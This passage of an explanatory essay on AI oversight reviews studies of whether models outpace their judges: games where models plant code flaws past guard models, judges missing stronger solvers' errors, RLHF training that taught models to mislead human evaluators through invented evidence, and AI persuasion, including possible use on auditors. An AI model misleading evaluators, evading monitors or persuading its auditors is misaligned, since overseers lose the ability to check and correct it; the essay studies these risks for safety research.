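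Houdinis gained more than guards only in the coding game, which relies most on automatic tests. A planted flaw had to pass the program's hidden unit tests, produce a wrong output on an input the Houdini chose, and escape the guard's notice. In Wargames, where another language model narrated the story and decided who won, stronger Houdinis did no better than weaker ones. These results don't support the idea that the overseer falls behind fastest where no checker exists.

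Even the coding result is weaker evidence about evasion than it seems. The Houdinis' line was steeper because more capable models were better programmers and planted more flaws that worked. A working flaw was no more likely to fool the guard when a more capable model had written it.

The study also has serious limits. The researchers ran the games in early 2025, mostly with models from 2024 or earlier, and the models played deceptive roles only because the researchers instructed them to. The debates used only 20 questions from each dataset. The strongest and weakest models were 274 points apart in general ability, so the estimates for a 400-point gap extend the fitted lines beyond the gap between any two models that played.

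### A judge that misses more as the work improves

More direct evidence comes from ordinary problem-solving, with no instruction to deceive. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and judge each other's solutions without seeing the correct answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The researchers compared the models only on problems that each model had sometimes got wrong, so differences in the problems don't explain the gap.

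Judges still recognised right solutions well, and did so slightly more often when the solver was stronger. If we assume for simplicity that a judge accepts every right solution, its J, which measures how useful a checker is as a reward, would be 0.68 for the weaker solver and 0.17 for the stronger one.

The difference matters a lot to someone who uses the judge as a filter. If the weaker solver gets 40 of 100 solutions right, the judge accepts all 40 and about 19 of the 60 wrong ones, so filtering raises the share of correct solutions from 40% to 68%. If the stronger solver gets 80 of 100 right, the judge accepts all 80 and about 17 of the 20 wrong ones, so filtering raises the share only from 80% to 83%.

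Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models' wrong solutions more often contained contradictions or arithmetic errors, or lacked a final answer. A stronger model might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, leaving no obvious error in the solution. The same decline appeared on general knowledge questions and in verbal reasoning, as well as when the judges were reasoning models and when the researchers varied the judge's instructions.

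In one of these variants, the judge was told to check the solution step by step. This is a weak form of decomposition, since one model still read everything and gave a single verdict, but it suggests that asking for smaller checks isn't enough. If the mistake is a missing case, every step in the solution may be correct. The overseer has to ask what the solution leaves out, which was also the harder part of judging the review of iron supplements. A better judge didn't solve the problem either. On the strongest models' solutions, GPT-4o was little more useful as a filter than a judge with 7 billion parameters.

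Mathematics with known answers is the standard example of a checkable domain, and a program with the answer key would have caught almost all of these errors. The study therefore shows how removing the checker affects oversight when the domain stays the same. It compares different finished models, so it doesn't show what happens to one policy during training. Gupta and Joshi add that nobody has directly measured such a decline during reinforcement learning, and that the idea that it extends to checkers with a reference answer is only a hypothesis.

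### An early experiment on misleading evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was for a time a leading piece of evidence that training widens the gap. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward imitates people's judgements. The researchers trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. People then judged the models' work from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

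On the stories, training barely changed accuracy, but people approved of more answers. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another, which was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. The trained models learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers. In programming, where the reward was passing the two simplest tests for each problem, the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The researchers chose this reward because their evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests themselves.

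A later replication, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), casts doubt on the story results. It found that the training code had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model's input didn't include the story. Since the policy couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it, training could only reward convincing arguments.

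When they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. In another run, they cut the stories again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original effect also depended on other details of the setup.

Chandna and colleagues repeated only the version with the general reward model, without the human evaluations. They found shortened problem descriptions in the programming task too, but didn't rerun its training. Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as a realistic feature of human evaluation. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human approval can reward a model for misleading people, but they argue that this experiment provides little evidence of how often that happens in ordinary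 training.

The flawed setup may still resemble some hard fuzzy tasks, in which the model can't work out the right answer and the judge couldn't recognise it. There, a model could become more misleading without becoming more capable, so a low capability score would be no protection. But in the replication, the model learned to answer correctly once it was able to earn reward that way, so the outcome depends heavily on capability.

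### Persuasion

Persuasion is hard to classify as a task with or without an automatic checker. A program can measure how much a conversation changed someone's opinion, but that measurement doesn't account for whether the persuader was honest.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. They compared the change with the change after an unrelated chat. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, all at least semifinalists in a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more.

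The AI advantage was larger when participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Much of the AI systems' persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. An AI system limited to roughly human length and speed did no better than coached debaters. The limits cut factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

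Listeners' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. Persuasive systems can be accurate, since Hackenburg and colleagues found some models more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others much less accurate. But a listener's approval would not help tell the two groups apart.

A decomposed overseer could do better because many of the claims can be checked separately, but checking them is slow. If each claim takes five minutes, checking 37 takes about three hours, for a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Checking 12 would take one hour. Separate checks also miss misleading omissions. If a persuader cited three towns where a policy worked and left out five where it failed, every claim would pass.

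The gap between capability and oversight here comes from a measure that covers only part of what people want. Hackenburg and colleagues used existing models with suitable instructions, but a developer could reward a model each time it changes someone's opinion. That could make the model more persuasive without making anyone better able to judge its honesty. A partial checker like this could widen the gap more than having no checker.

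Hackenburg and colleagues also mention that a misaligned system could use persuasion on its auditors. Their experiments don't test this, because the participants were ordinary survey-takers, not auditors with time and tools for checking. Their result does suggest that limiting how much and how quickly a model can write to its judge would be an easy precaution. DeepMind also needed a word limit for its critic, though for a different reason.

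The effect of the AI conversations on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again 5 to 10 months later. That is reassuring about political opinions but less so about oversight, because a judge's verdict can be used in training, or to approve a release, long before the judge reconsiders it.

### The lack of a common scale

Nobody can yet say in which domain the gap is widest, because no scale covers all of them. Researchers measure mathematical ability by the share of problems solved, research by reviewers' scores and persuasion by changes of opinion, and points on these scales aren't equivalent. Elo ratings make the guard and the Houdini comparable within one game but not across games, because a 10% success rate means something different in a game where guessing wins half the time. The ratings also rely on Chatbot Arena scores, which partly reflect which answers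 people like.

The gap between capability and oversight may be hardest to observe where it is widest, because measuring capability requires a reliable judge. In the invented example, the model's capability in research judgement was 50 and oversight was 35. An overseer who can't judge work beyond 35 can't tell that the model has reached 50, and only someone with better judgement could.

One possible unit is the time an expert would need to do the task. Capability would then be the longest task on which the model usually produces acceptable work, and oversight the longest task on which the overseer reliably tells acceptable work from unacceptable. Even with this unit, the ranking could depend on how we compare the two lengths. Suppose a model can write proofs that would take an expert ten hours, and its overseer can judge those that would take up to five. In research, suppose the figures are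 four hours and one. The gap is wider for proofs if we subtract (five hours compared with three), but wider for research if we divide (a ratio of four compared with two).

A fair comparison would have to settle that choice in advance and use the same model, the same overseer and the same time per judgement in every domain. Experts with much more time would supply the true verdicts, which the researchers would keep out of training. The overseer should judge the work both unaided and with the task divided into parts, since the claim is about what decomposition can check. It should also judge outputs from a policy trained against it. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's errors on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and a decomposed overseer's errors should be measured the same way.

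To isolate the effect of the checker, researchers could train two copies of a model on mathematics alone, one with the answer key and one with only a judge. They would then measure how much each copy had improved and how many of its errors the judge still caught without the key. Zhou and colleagues hid the answers from the judges but did not train any models. DeepMind compared training with and without a checker, but mainly to measure how accurate the policy became.

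Research judgement would remain the hardest domain to include, because the experts' own verdicts are uncertain. If an overseer matched the labels in Anthropic's benchmark of safety proposals more often than most researchers do, it might have better judgement or it might only share the labellers' prejudices, and the score alone wouldn't be enough to tell which.
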